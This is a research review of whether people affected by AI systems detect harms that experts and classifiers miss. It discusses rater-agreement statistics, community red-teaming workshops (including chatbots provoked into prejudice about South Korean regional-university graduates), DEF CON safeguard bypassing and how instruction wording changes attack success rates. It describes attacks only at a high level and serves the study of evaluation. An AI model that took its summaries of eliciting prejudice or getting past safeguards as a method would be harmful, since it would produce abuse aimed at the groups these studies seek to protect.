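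Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) used a more objective measure in *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting*. They interviewed participants before several community workshops, turned each interview into a diagram of causes and effects, and compared these diagrams with the model the group built together. Participants came to agree more closely on which factors mattered and how they were connected.

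This kind of alignment helps a group that has to act together, but it doesn't make the shared model correct. In the invented valley where farms disappeared, a workshop could have persuaded everyone that falling prices were to blame. The one farmer who had watched the neighbours retire without heirs would then have moved towards the group's view. The agreement score would have risen, even though the model had lost its most important observation.

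None of these reviews reports how many valid faults participants found that experts had missed. The case surveys could hardly have counted these, because readers can only score what the original authors wrote down. An author explaining how a landfill dispute ended has little reason to list the faults engineers already knew about, and without that list nobody can tell which of the residents' objections were new.

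## Labelling studies: who recognises harm in AI outputs

Labelling studies of AI come closer than the environmental reviews to comparing what affected people and experts notice. Researchers show the same outputs to several people, who each mark an output as harmful or safe, or score how harmful it is. The researchers can compare these verdicts on each output. Because the researchers choose the outputs, they learn only whether people recognise a failure when shown one, which is easier than finding one.

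### DisaBench

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, May 2026) describes a test developed at Microsoft of how language models treat disabled people. The team began with five one-hour online workshops for more than 100 disabled people, recruited through a network for disabled employees. Participants described harms from their own use of AI, while red-teamers and disabled contributors tried to provoke harmful answers from several models. The team sorted the results into 12 categories, including dangerous physical advice, stereotyping, pity, and "erasure" (ignoring a disability where it matters). Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't find meaningful.

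The team then wrote 175 prompts. Eighty-one were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg, and 94 were adversarial, such as a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. The team put every prompt to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4, which gave 525 responses. Four people with lived experience of disability judged the responses, with two raters for each response, and did not know which model had produced it. When the two raters disagreed, the decision went to a fifth person, who had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability.

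| Verdicts of the two raters | Responses | Adjudicator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 67 | not asked |
| Both safe | 315 | not asked |
| One harmful, one safe | 143 | 57 harmful, 86 safe |

The two raters agreed on 382 responses and judged 67 of them (17.5%) harmful. Including the adjudicator's decisions raised the rate to 23.6% (124 of 525). The rate would have been 40% (210 of 525) if one rater's objection were enough to count a response as harmful, and 13% (67 of 525) if both had to object.

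Ordinary prompts produced harmful responses 13.9% of the time. When a blind user wanted to know whether an egg was done, the model told them to touch the hot pan. A user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for everything that could go wrong outside and received a full list. Both answers were polite and did what the user asked, so a tester looking for abuse could easily approve them.

The two raters agreed on 73% of the responses, which sounds high. But most responses were safe, so the raters would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

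kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters chose "harmful" in 277 of their 1,050 verdicts (about 26%). Two people who each labelled a random 26% of the responses harmful would agree on about 61% of all responses. With observed agreement of 0.73, kappa is therefore roughly (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kim and colleagues also report an average of 0.31, with individual values from 0.10 to 0.72. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), although each of these categories had only 10 or 11 prompts.

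### Does lived experience catch what standard evaluation misses?

Kim and colleagues conclude that it does. They ran two automated classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech detector, on the same responses. The classifiers flagged 1% and 2% of the responses that the human raters had labelled harmful, or no more than three each. A company that relied on these two tools would miss almost all the harms in this test.

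However, neither tool was designed to detect these harms. Advice to touch a hot pan contains no hate speech, so a hate-speech detector that does not flag it is working as intended. Classifiers are also no substitute for expert evaluators. A fair comparison would require giving the same 525 responses and 12 categories to people with relevant professional training, such as safety testers and occupational therapists, and checking which harms they missed.

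The adjudicator comes closest to being such an expert. Kim and colleagues say that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category, but they give no figures. Overall, the adjudicator called 40% of the disputed responses harmful. Half of the raters' verdicts on those responses were "harmful", because a response counted as disputed only if exactly one of its two raters had called it harmful.

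A better comparison is between the adjudicator and another rater with lived experience. The four raters called 26% of responses harmful overall, so a fifth rater like them would probably have flagged between 26% and 50% of the disputed ones. A standard model of how raters vary (the beta-binomial), fitted to the counts in the table, predicts about 37%, or 53 responses. The adjudicator flagged 57. On these totals, the adjudicator was no more lenient than another disabled rater would have been.

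The adjudicator also never saw the 315 responses that both raters had passed, so the study could not detect any harms in them that a red-teamer would have recognised. It therefore can't compare what each group added.

The choice of raters is a further reason for caution. All three authors served as annotators and had helped define the harms they were looking for. The team had no direct experience of deafness, so neither did the raters who judged responses about hearing. To protect the raters' privacy, the team will not release their verdicts, so nobody else can check whether the matching raters noticed more.

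Any developer can now use the prompts, so the test is still useful. The workshops and the veto also helped to produce a list of harms that the two classifiers could not detect. This supports involving disabled people in deciding what to test for, but it is much weaker evidence that they judge the results better than experts do.

### Comparing raters inside and outside the group

Other researchers have made the comparison directly by showing outputs about a particular group to both its members ("insiders") and other people ("outsiders"). In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked people to provoke a Google chatbot into hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender. Separate raters then judged the conversations, and the insiders among them said the chatbot had broken the rules in 45%.

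The figure for outsiders is unclear because the paper's text gives 30% and its table of results gives 39%. Neither is consistent with the table's separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes, which are both 41%. The real gap is therefore probably nearer five percentage points than 15. The gap was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

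The two groups also seemed to notice different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Outsiders were also readier to excuse a conversation that contained a disclaimer.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested this with 200 social media comments, 175 ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 harmless. On a ten-point toxicity scale, disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.07 and non-disabled raters gave them 6.01. The averages for the harmless comments were almost the same, at 2.55 and 2.44, which suggests that disabled raters were not simply quicker to call things toxic.

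This is some of the best evidence that members of an affected group recognise more harm than outsiders do. But the harmless comments were easy to identify, since many had nothing to do with disability. A harder test would include remarks that sound ableist but aren't. The researchers had also found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them, so it is unsurprising that other disabled people objected too.

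Phutane and colleagues also show how much the choice of automated tool matters. Three toxicity classifiers rated the ableist comments 3.3 to 4.0 on average, while four language models rated them 5.3 to 6.9. A benchmark graded by a language model would probably have come closer to the disabled raters in DisaBench than the two classifiers did. Language models can also be too strict. Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word is a slur against people with dwarfism, while disabled raters gave it 1.33.

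For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the outsiders usually found more harm. Posts about Asian people were the main exception.

Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" for cases where outsiders accept a post that insiders find toxic, and "amplified harm" for cases where outsiders object to a post that insiders find benign. Amplified harm matters to developers because a filter trained on outsiders' judgements may block people from discussing their own lives. If an agency asked claimants only which of its chatbot's answers were harmful, it would not discover that the chatbot was refusing reasonable questions.

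Both terms imply that insiders are right. The researchers then trained three versions of a classifier, one on insiders' verdicts, one on outsiders' and one on a mixture, and tested all three against insiders' verdicts. The insider version scored 75.2%, the mixed version 74.9% and the outsider version 72.3%. The insider version had a built-in advantage, because its training data and the test answers both came from insiders. Even so, it beat the mixed version by only about two of the 669 test posts.

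*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, October 2026) reported that lived experience made no detectable difference to harm ratings. The researchers recruited 104 people to rate posts about immigration, religion or gender, choosing some for their direct experience of the topic and others for their lack of it. They designed the 30 posts to look reasonable to most readers but suggest something worse to people with experience of the topic, which should have made those people more likely to recognise harm. Participants with experience said the posts felt more relevant to them, but they did not rate them as more harmful (p = 0.61).

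A short conversation beforehand did make a difference. Some participants read about a local dispute and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their own lives. They then rated the posts as more harmful (3.12 out of 5) than did participants who went straight to the task (2.78). The conversation raised ratings among people with and without the relevant experience, and slightly lowered agreement between raters.

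Munir and colleagues think experience influences a judgement only when something brings it to mind. This would explain why recruiting people with relevant experience had so little effect, and it suggests an agency should ask claimants about their dealings with the benefits system before showing them a chatbot's answers. But the conversation may also have led participants to think the researchers were looking for harm. The study was small, and its categories were broad. For instance, it counted anyone who had moved to Canada, from any country, as having lived experience of immigration.

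### Trained safety raters

None of these comparisons included outsiders professionally trained to spot harm. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) offer a closer comparison with expert evaluation in *Whose View of Safety?* They took 1,000 AI-generated images that five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged. They recruited 637 people, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, and had 20 to 30 of them score each image.

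The trained raters and two automated classifiers missed many images that the recruits scored as showing bias. The trained raters did better on violent and sexually explicit images. This fits the prediction that people with relevant experience are most useful where harm depends on social context.

The comparison was not quite fair to the trained raters, though. The researchers had deliberately picked images those raters disagreed on, which would make any group look unreliable. They also asked each recruit how harmful an image was to them and would be to others, and used the higher score. The trained raters had to apply a written policy, whereas the recruits gave their own opinions. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so some of them may have belonged to the groups the images insulted.

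Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how much the makeup of a small panel matters. They repeatedly drew five verdicts from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the first panel would usually flag and the second would usually pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, the count was between 24 and 28 of the 450 images in the bias category, or about 6%. Flagging these extra images is useful if the verdicts are right, but for the great majority of images, a panel's ethnicity would not have reliably changed the result.

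### Disagreement within communities

Members of an affected group can disagree about what is harmful, so a developer who trusts insiders still has to decide which ones. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked 110 disabled people to look for subtle ableism in short stories written by GPT-4o. Everyone read a story about their own type of disability, and all had a degree and some training on diversity or disability. Agreement, measured by kappa, still ranged from only 0.18 for people with reduced mobility to 0.40 for people with intellectual or learning disabilities.

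In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. About a third of participants called this ableist because it treats making coffee as an achievement. The rest presumably read it as a woman enjoying her morning. A panel of three might easily include two people who object, or none.

The researchers then combined the participants' objections into one set of comments per story, and had GPT-4o produce its own set. Another group of disabled people judged both sets, believing that an AI had written them all. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time. Overall, 44% preferred the AI's comments, 23% preferred the human ones and the rest had no preference.

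This does not show that AI can replace disabled testers. Readers seem to have liked the AI's comments partly for their style, and GPT-4o had drafted the summaries of the human comments, which the researchers corrected by hand. Readers mainly judged comments that someone had already made, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about missed harms. Its most useful feature is that a second group from the same community checked the findings of the first.

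Some groups have a more distinct shared view than others. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04 and Latinx raters 0.99. Black raters scored 1.12, and Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39. It is therefore hard to predict what a panel member will object to just from knowing that she is a woman, but a more specific group may have a more distinct view.

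Experts disagree as well. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial of a test for chatbots that talk to suicidal users, in which clinicians who rated the same conversation chose the same verdict only 36% to 48% of the time. A later validation of the test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reports much better agreement, at 0.77 after correcting for chance. When clinicians still disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Low agreement in DisaBench is therefore no reason to dismiss lived experience in particular, and better agreement may be achievable. Better agreement would not prove that the verdicts were right, since raters who follow the same rulebook can repeat its mistakes.

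Some disagreement between raters may not reflect a real difference of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer rating questions without having a settled view, or understand the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. One remedy is to ask each rater some questions twice. If a claimant calls an answer harmful the first time and safe the second, it makes little sense to treat either rating as the community's view.

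### Better detection or a different definition of harm?

When insiders flag more outputs than outsiders do, they may be noticing something outsiders overlook. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. About 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Each group had only about two dozen raters, but the gap is large. Some of the White raters may not have thought about what a lynching tree was, and would probably have changed their minds if someone had explained.

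Or the groups may see the same thing and disagree about whether it is harmful. Everyone who read the coffee story understood it, and no further fact would settle whether it was insulting. If one group objects to such a sentence and another doesn't, they define harm differently, and it is misleading to say that either made an error.

Each explanation is probably true of some outputs, and an overall harm rate mixes the two. Phutane and colleagues found that disabled raters were stricter only about ableist comments, which fits the first explanation better. The conversation that raised harm ratings among people with and without relevant experience fits the second at least as well as the first.

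Statistical models can separate some of this. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to language models that grade hateful comments. Leaving out two terms for the question asked and the rating scale, it has the form:

log-odds of a higher rating = hatefulness of the comment − rater's usual threshold − rater's extra threshold for comments about that group

A rater who is strict about everything has a low usual threshold, while one who is strict only about comments on one group has a negative extra threshold for that group. Of the 126 extra thresholds estimated for language models, 82 were statistically significant. Researchers could use the same method to check whether disabled raters are stricter in general or only about disability. But they couldn't tell with this method whether the extra strictness comes from knowledge or sensitivity, because both would produce the same ratings.

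Answering that question requires a reference standard, and the choice of standard can determine which group looks unreliable. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the ratings of the 1,000 images to check whether images a group scored higher were more likely to be unsafe by the chosen standard. Latinx and East Asian groups matched the standard least well when it was the trained raters, and Black groups did when it was the rest of the crowd.

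Mishra and colleagues suggest that the trained raters' guidelines may have covered harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement did. A developer who screened raters by their agreement with the crowd might therefore have dismissed the Black raters, whose ratings were closer to the experts'. The researchers warn against using their method to exclude groups in this way.

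When a harm has physical or legal consequences, such as a burn from a hot pan or a wrong benefits deadline, affected people may notice the failure first, but anyone can confirm it. Insults and humiliation can't be confirmed this way, and the people targeted have the strongest claim to decide what counts as harm because they bear the consequences. The best objection to letting them decide alone is that they disagree among themselves, so somebody still has to choose the panel and how many objections count as a failure. In DisaBench, that choice could have moved the harm rate from 13% to 40%. Developers should therefore commit to a rule before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that makes their product look safest.

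Evaluators can also find out how much of a disagreement is due to missing knowledge by sharing the reasons behind it. When two raters in STAR were far apart, a third read both explanations before giving a verdict. A welfare agency could adapt this if claimants objected to, say, 18 answers that its experts had passed. The experts could read the claimants' reasons, mixed with a few made-up objections to check that they don't accept anything that sounds plausible. If they accept 11 of the 18 and reject the made-up ones, the claimants knew something about those 11 answers that the experts hadn't considered. The other seven may be false alarms, or the two groups may disagree about what counts as harm. The agency should publish those seven separately, with both sides' arguments.

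## Workshops: audits and red-teaming by affected people

In a workshop, affected people usually have to find a system's failures themselves, whereas in a labelling study they judge outputs that researchers chose. The workshop task is closer to what a developer would want from them before release. Recent workshops show that affected people can find failures, sometimes in under an hour. The workshops are much weaker evidence that affected people find failures that experts would miss, because the researchers did not also give the system to a matched group of experts.

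### Graduates of regional universities in South Korea

South Koreans have a derogatory word, *jibangdae*, for universities outside the Seoul area. People who attended them often face prejudice when they apply for jobs or look for a partner. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to get chatbots to express this prejudice.

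After a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, each participant spent 45 minutes with a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. They recorded every attempt and rated the chatbot's reply. Of 82 attempts, they rated 52 (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. Most participants struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. Fourteen participants said that 45 minutes was too short.

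The chatbots were already on the market, so their makers had had a chance to find these failures and may have known about them. A company may decide to allow some prejudiced text, for example in fiction. The participants seem to have recognised this problem, since they rated some replies as ambiguous because they had asked for the stereotype too directly. The failures are clearer when the chatbot went beyond the request. Kim and colleagues counted 17 instances of a chatbot adding a prejudice that the participant had not supplied.

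Participants drew on slights they had experienced or heard about, and several thought that outsiders could not have done the same. They may be right, but no outsiders attempted the task. A graduate of a prestigious Seoul university may have heard just as many of these slights from people who expected the graduate to agree.

The results are also hard to interpret because participants rated their own. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but they may have been better at finding prejudice or just readier to call a reply harmful. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having other people rate the replies without knowing who had obtained them.

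### Psychological harm to participants

Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. It rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08, calculated as:

effect size = average change / standard deviation of the changes

If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of similar people would finish the task more distressed than they started. Negative emotions rose nearly as much as distress (1.00). Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less of their group (0.47). Their opinion of themselves as individuals did not change detectably.

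Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some participants thought the chatbot was repeating what most people privately believe, and one said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

All this happened despite careful precautions. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and warned the rest about what they might read. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and anyone could stop early on full pay. Afterwards, participants had a rest break with a guided meditation, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. Kim and colleagues did not compare these safeguards, so it is unclear which helped. Screening can also weaken the test, because it may exclude the people whom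 the chatbot would hurt most.

The study had no control group, and anyone might feel worse after 45 minutes of trying to make a chatbot cruel. It also had no follow-up, so the distress may have passed within hours. The benefits are even less certain. In interviews after the task, participants said they felt more able to question AI and to protect others like them, and most wanted to take part again. This reported gain in agency matters, but the researchers measured only distress, not agency, both before and after the task.

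Other kinds of testing may be much less upsetting. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes a workshop in which 17 teenagers examined image generators, image search and autocomplete. They laughed together as they found problems, and one spent much of the time checking facts about sharks.

A developer could therefore ask affected people to try ordinary questions and leave most deliberate attempts to provoke the system to software or professional red-teamers. Ordinary questions can reveal many problems, as they did in DisaBench. Kim and colleagues also suggest counting good answers as successes. In their study, participants succeeded only when a chatbot insulted people like them, and some were relieved to fail. A welfare agency could ask each claimant for the best answer they received as well as the worst.

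### Auditing systems that nobody has built

Affected people can also look for harms before there is a system to test. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute workshop that the organisation Queer in AI held at a conference in 2025. The 16 queer participants had backgrounds in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy. They split into four groups, and each group received a description of one hypothetical system:

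- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that makes money from personalised adverts
- software that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- a project that pays workers to label hateful content.

The groups had 30 minutes to list possible harms on a worksheet with four categories, which researchers first developed for risks to children online. "Content" covers what the system produces or removes, and "conduct" covers the behaviour it enables. "Contact" covers the relationships it creates or cuts off, and "contract" covers the terms people have to accept. The groups considered these categories at each stage of a system's life, from choosing the problem to evaluating the result.

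The group with the advert-funded chatbot worried that it would show casino adverts to someone who had mentioned a gambling problem. The group with the image filter wanted to know who had defined "sexually explicit", and feared that the filter would remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people. The therapy group also said that the chatbot's benefits may outweigh its harms for someone who cannot safely see a therapist.

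A developer can run this kind of workshop before anyone has written any code, when it is still fairly easy to change who pays for the system or what it is for. But the groups were discussing a hypothetical chatbot, so nobody can check whether it would show the adverts they predicted.

Pranav and colleagues say that without a comparison they cannot show that technical audits miss these harms. They can show only that the harms fit patterns researchers have already documented. That makes the harms more believable, but it also suggests that experts already knew about many of them and that a specialist who had read the same research might have written much the same list.

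The participants were nearly experts themselves, so the workshop provides little evidence of what queer people outside the AI field would add. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may also explain why groups with different systems reached similar conclusions.

### A planted fault in a search engine

Researchers can find out what testers miss by giving them a system with a known fault. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Eyes on the Ranker* with 21 people recruited through a university campus in Glasgow. Technical knowledge wasn't required. In three workshops of two and a half hours each, participants used a search engine that the researchers had built to rank Wikipedia articles.

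It had two ranking methods. One looked for the words in the query, and the other used a neural network to estimate which articles matched the query's meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the neural method got a perfect score of 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, while word-matching scored 0.09.

Participants nevertheless noticed that the neural method's results were mostly European men. One of their notes read, "All dead? All men?" The relevance score could not have revealed this, because it takes no account of who the results are about.

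However, experts have other measures that might well have revealed the skew. The researchers took their articles from a collection used in an expert evaluation of fair ranking, which scores search engines on whether different groups get fair exposure. The participants also had a good idea of what to look for, because the organisers had first shown them Wikipedia results for "chemist", in which women and ethnic minorities were noticeably scarce.

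In the last task, the researchers planted the fault by adding a few words to the title and summary of one woman's biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five for "Tylenol", an American brand of painkiller. They showed only five results to make the odd one easier to spot. Participants accepted the list at first, and the results were described in one note as "quite relevant". They became suspicious only after the facilitators asked them several times to look more closely.

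Rezk and colleagues think that participants trusted the neural method too much because it had worked well earlier. This is plausible, but participants in every workshop did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness could also explain why they missed the fault. Some may not have known the brand, since British shops sell the drug as paracetamol. The result fits the prediction that affected people will struggle with technical faults, but no experts attempted the task, and they might have missed the fault too.

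More studies should plant faults. Suppose a welfare agency hides ten in a test version of its chatbot, five about benefit rules and five about claimants' circumstances:

| | Rule faults found | Circumstance faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Experts | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Because the faults are planted, nobody needs to argue about whether they are real, and the agency can count the ones each group missed, which it can't do with natural failures. But somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so the method can't measure how well claimants find problems that nobody has imagined. Their ability to find such problems may be the best reason for inviting them.

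### Teachers in Hawaiʻi

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Fifteen of the teachers already used AI in their teaching. The workshops were mainly meant to design tools for auditing AI, but the teachers first discussed outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers had chosen these outputs with the help of local educators, so this part tested whether teachers could recognize problems more than whether they could find them on their own.

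The teachers worried about five kinds of cultural misrepresentation: false information, superficial references, Western accounts of history, a lack of diversity, and the treatment of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. For example, one output was a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a crop associated with the colonisation of Hawaiʻi. In another, a chatbot playing Captain Cook described his voyages as feats of navigation. The teachers thought a picture of a "modern classroom" looked decades old and all the children in it seemed to be Polynesian.

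While planning lessons, one teacher had already caught ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Māui. Anyone can confirm that mistake by comparing the stories, but other judgements can't be checked against a source. A participant explained that two people can interpret the same Hawaiian proverb quite differently, so listeners decide whether to trust an interpretation by asking who taught the person giving it. A panel judging whether a chatbot had misread a proverb would first have to agree on whose teaching to accept.

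The teachers differed in what they noticed. In one workshop, some saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle, and participants had never heard of the carved bamboo stamp that another image misrepresented. In a different workshop, a Native Hawaiian participant rejected the image of the stamp and predicted that new teachers from the mainland "would just use it without thinking twice".

All 22 taught in Hawaiian schools, so a developer looking for "teachers in Hawaiʻi" could have recruited any of them. This fits Collins and Evans's distinction between having experience and having a stake.

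### The claim that users find what experts overlook

Zhao and colleagues write that users can often find issues that expert auditors have missed. Many papers on AI auditing make a similar claim, and much of the evidence for it goes back to *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the way people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use in daily life.

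Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases. In the best known, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces and cut out Black ones, although the company said it had tested the service for bias. They also describe a team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

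Developers' tests clearly miss things that users later notice. But the researchers started with cases they already knew, searched news and social media for more, and included only those in which users had detected or investigated a problem. Faults that a company's testers fix before launch also don't usually make the news, so the collection can't show how often users find a failure before experts do.

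Many of the "everyday users" were also experts. In nine of the 15 cases, the account begins with a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. One was Joy Buolamwini, who found that face-analysis software failed to detect her face. She already had expertise in algorithmic bias, and went on to test several commercial products formally. Shen and colleagues are open about this, because they define an everyday audit by how people came across the problem, not by what they knew. The cases therefore don't show how much lived experience contributed apart from technical skill.

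The second main source, *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023, first circulated in 2022), repeats the claim and cites the 2021 paper for it. Its own data come from interviews and design sessions with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. They help explain why companies involve users and what goes wrong, but the study did not test who finds more failures.

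Both papers say that users find these problems once a system is in use. Later papers sometimes omit this condition. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites an exploratory case study for the idea that user-driven audits can sometimes be more effective than expert ones. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 paper for the "finding" that regular users uncover nuanced failures that experts overlook. A reader could easily conclude from these citations that someone had tested users against experts.

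### Do failures found after release support testing before it?

They support it only in part, because a released system has far more users than any test has participants. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day, and somebody will soon post a screenshot. If 20 claimants hold ten conversations each before launch, the chance that any of them sees it is about 0.2%. Twenty experts holding the same number of random conversations would have the same chance. In such a case, users find what the experts missed because there are far more users.

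Some failures also depend on the public's behaviour. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours of its launch users had turned it racist and misogynistic. A friendly panel would probably not have found this problem before then.

The 2021 cases are better evidence for early testing when a failure is common within an identifiable group. A Muslim tester who uploaded a few photographs of local mosques might well have found the captioning error in minutes. An expert who thought to test photographs of mosques would have found it just as quickly, but a Muslim tester could find it without anyone planning that test.

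Workshops can also copy some of what makes everyday auditing effective. Participants could bring their own photographs, letters and questions, and build on one another's discoveries as the Twitter users did. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that supports this kind of work on image generators. In a three-week discussion described in the paper, 17 users posted 62 comments on 43 reports. Some added evidence, while others argued that an output was not harmful.

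### How instructions change what testers find

Even the wording of the task can change the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a particular risk and defined it in detail.

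They then rewrote the instructions from five exercises with human testers, including the South Korean study, into 45 versions. An AI system followed each version to attack five language models, and another judged the replies. This gave 20,812 usable results.

| Instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
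| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Testers would succeed in about 217 of 1,000 attempts with examples and 144 of 1,000 without. If an agency gave examples to its claimants but not its experts, the claimants might appear 50% better at finding failures even if they knew nothing the experts didn't.

Naming the risk more precisely in the instructions had mixed effects. For physical harm, the broadest instructions produced the most successes. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions produced the most, followed by the broadest, and those in between produced the fewest.

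The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Some of the five original sets had examples and others did not, so other differences between the sets could explain part of the gap. All the testers were AI systems, and people may respond differently. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

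Examples might lead people to find the same problem many times and overlook others, so finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. The practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry. They wanted to guide users without passing on the company's own blind spots. In the search-engine workshops, the "chemist" example may have helped participants notice when women were missing from the results without preparing them to notice a manipulated result.

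A developer can also limit what a community panel finds through the instructions it gives, without rejecting any of the panel's reports. For example, claimants asked to look for rude answers may not mention a wrong deadline. Any published account of a panel's findings should therefore include the instructions the panel was given.

### Looking for a comparison with experts

Public red-teaming events seem promising because large numbers of people attack the same systems. Schwartz and colleagues recommend public red-teaming as a complement to expert red-teaming, but according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), few people have tried to run large programmes of this kind.

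One of the largest events took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Park and colleagues report that more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, and found ways around their safeguards. This was a broad test by outsiders, but conference attendees poorly represent people who depend on a benefits chatbot. The number of successful attacks also doesn't show which failures the companies' own red teams had already found.

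Park and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, but of tools rather than groups of people. They had 71 people look for failures in a shopping chatbot, both with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. A study comparing claimants with experts would therefore have to give both groups the same software, because otherwise any difference between them might be due to the software.

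A drawback of this help was that participants often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. If claimants did the same, their reports might contain less of the experience the agency had invited them to share.

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing insiders with outsiders on effectiveness and psychological burden, and their own study would be a good starting point. Twenty graduates of regional universities, 20 graduates of prestigious Seoul universities and 20 professional red-teamers could test the same chatbot under the same conditions. A mixed panel could then judge the chatbot's replies without knowing which group had prompted them.

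If the regional graduates found more kinds of prejudice than the other two groups, the most likely reason would be their lived experience. If the Seoul graduates found just as many kinds with less distress, there would be little reason to ask people targeted by a stereotype to elicit it from the system, though they might still be the best people to judge the replies.

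## Public agency records: consultation before an algorithm goes live

Workshops can show whether affected people find failures, but not whether the organisation behind a system would act on them. Public agencies sometimes publish enough for outsiders to check this. Officials in Amsterdam and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consulted people outside government before launching algorithms that would help choose whom to investigate. In Amsterdam, the council representing welfare recipients asked the city to stop. In Allegheny County, it is hard to tell what people asked for.

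### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of the cases they receive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to choose cases better with an algorithm called Smart Check.

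The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The system would replace the caseworker's first judgement with a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits. Applications scoring above a threshold would go to investigators, who would still make their own decisions. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It predicted that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

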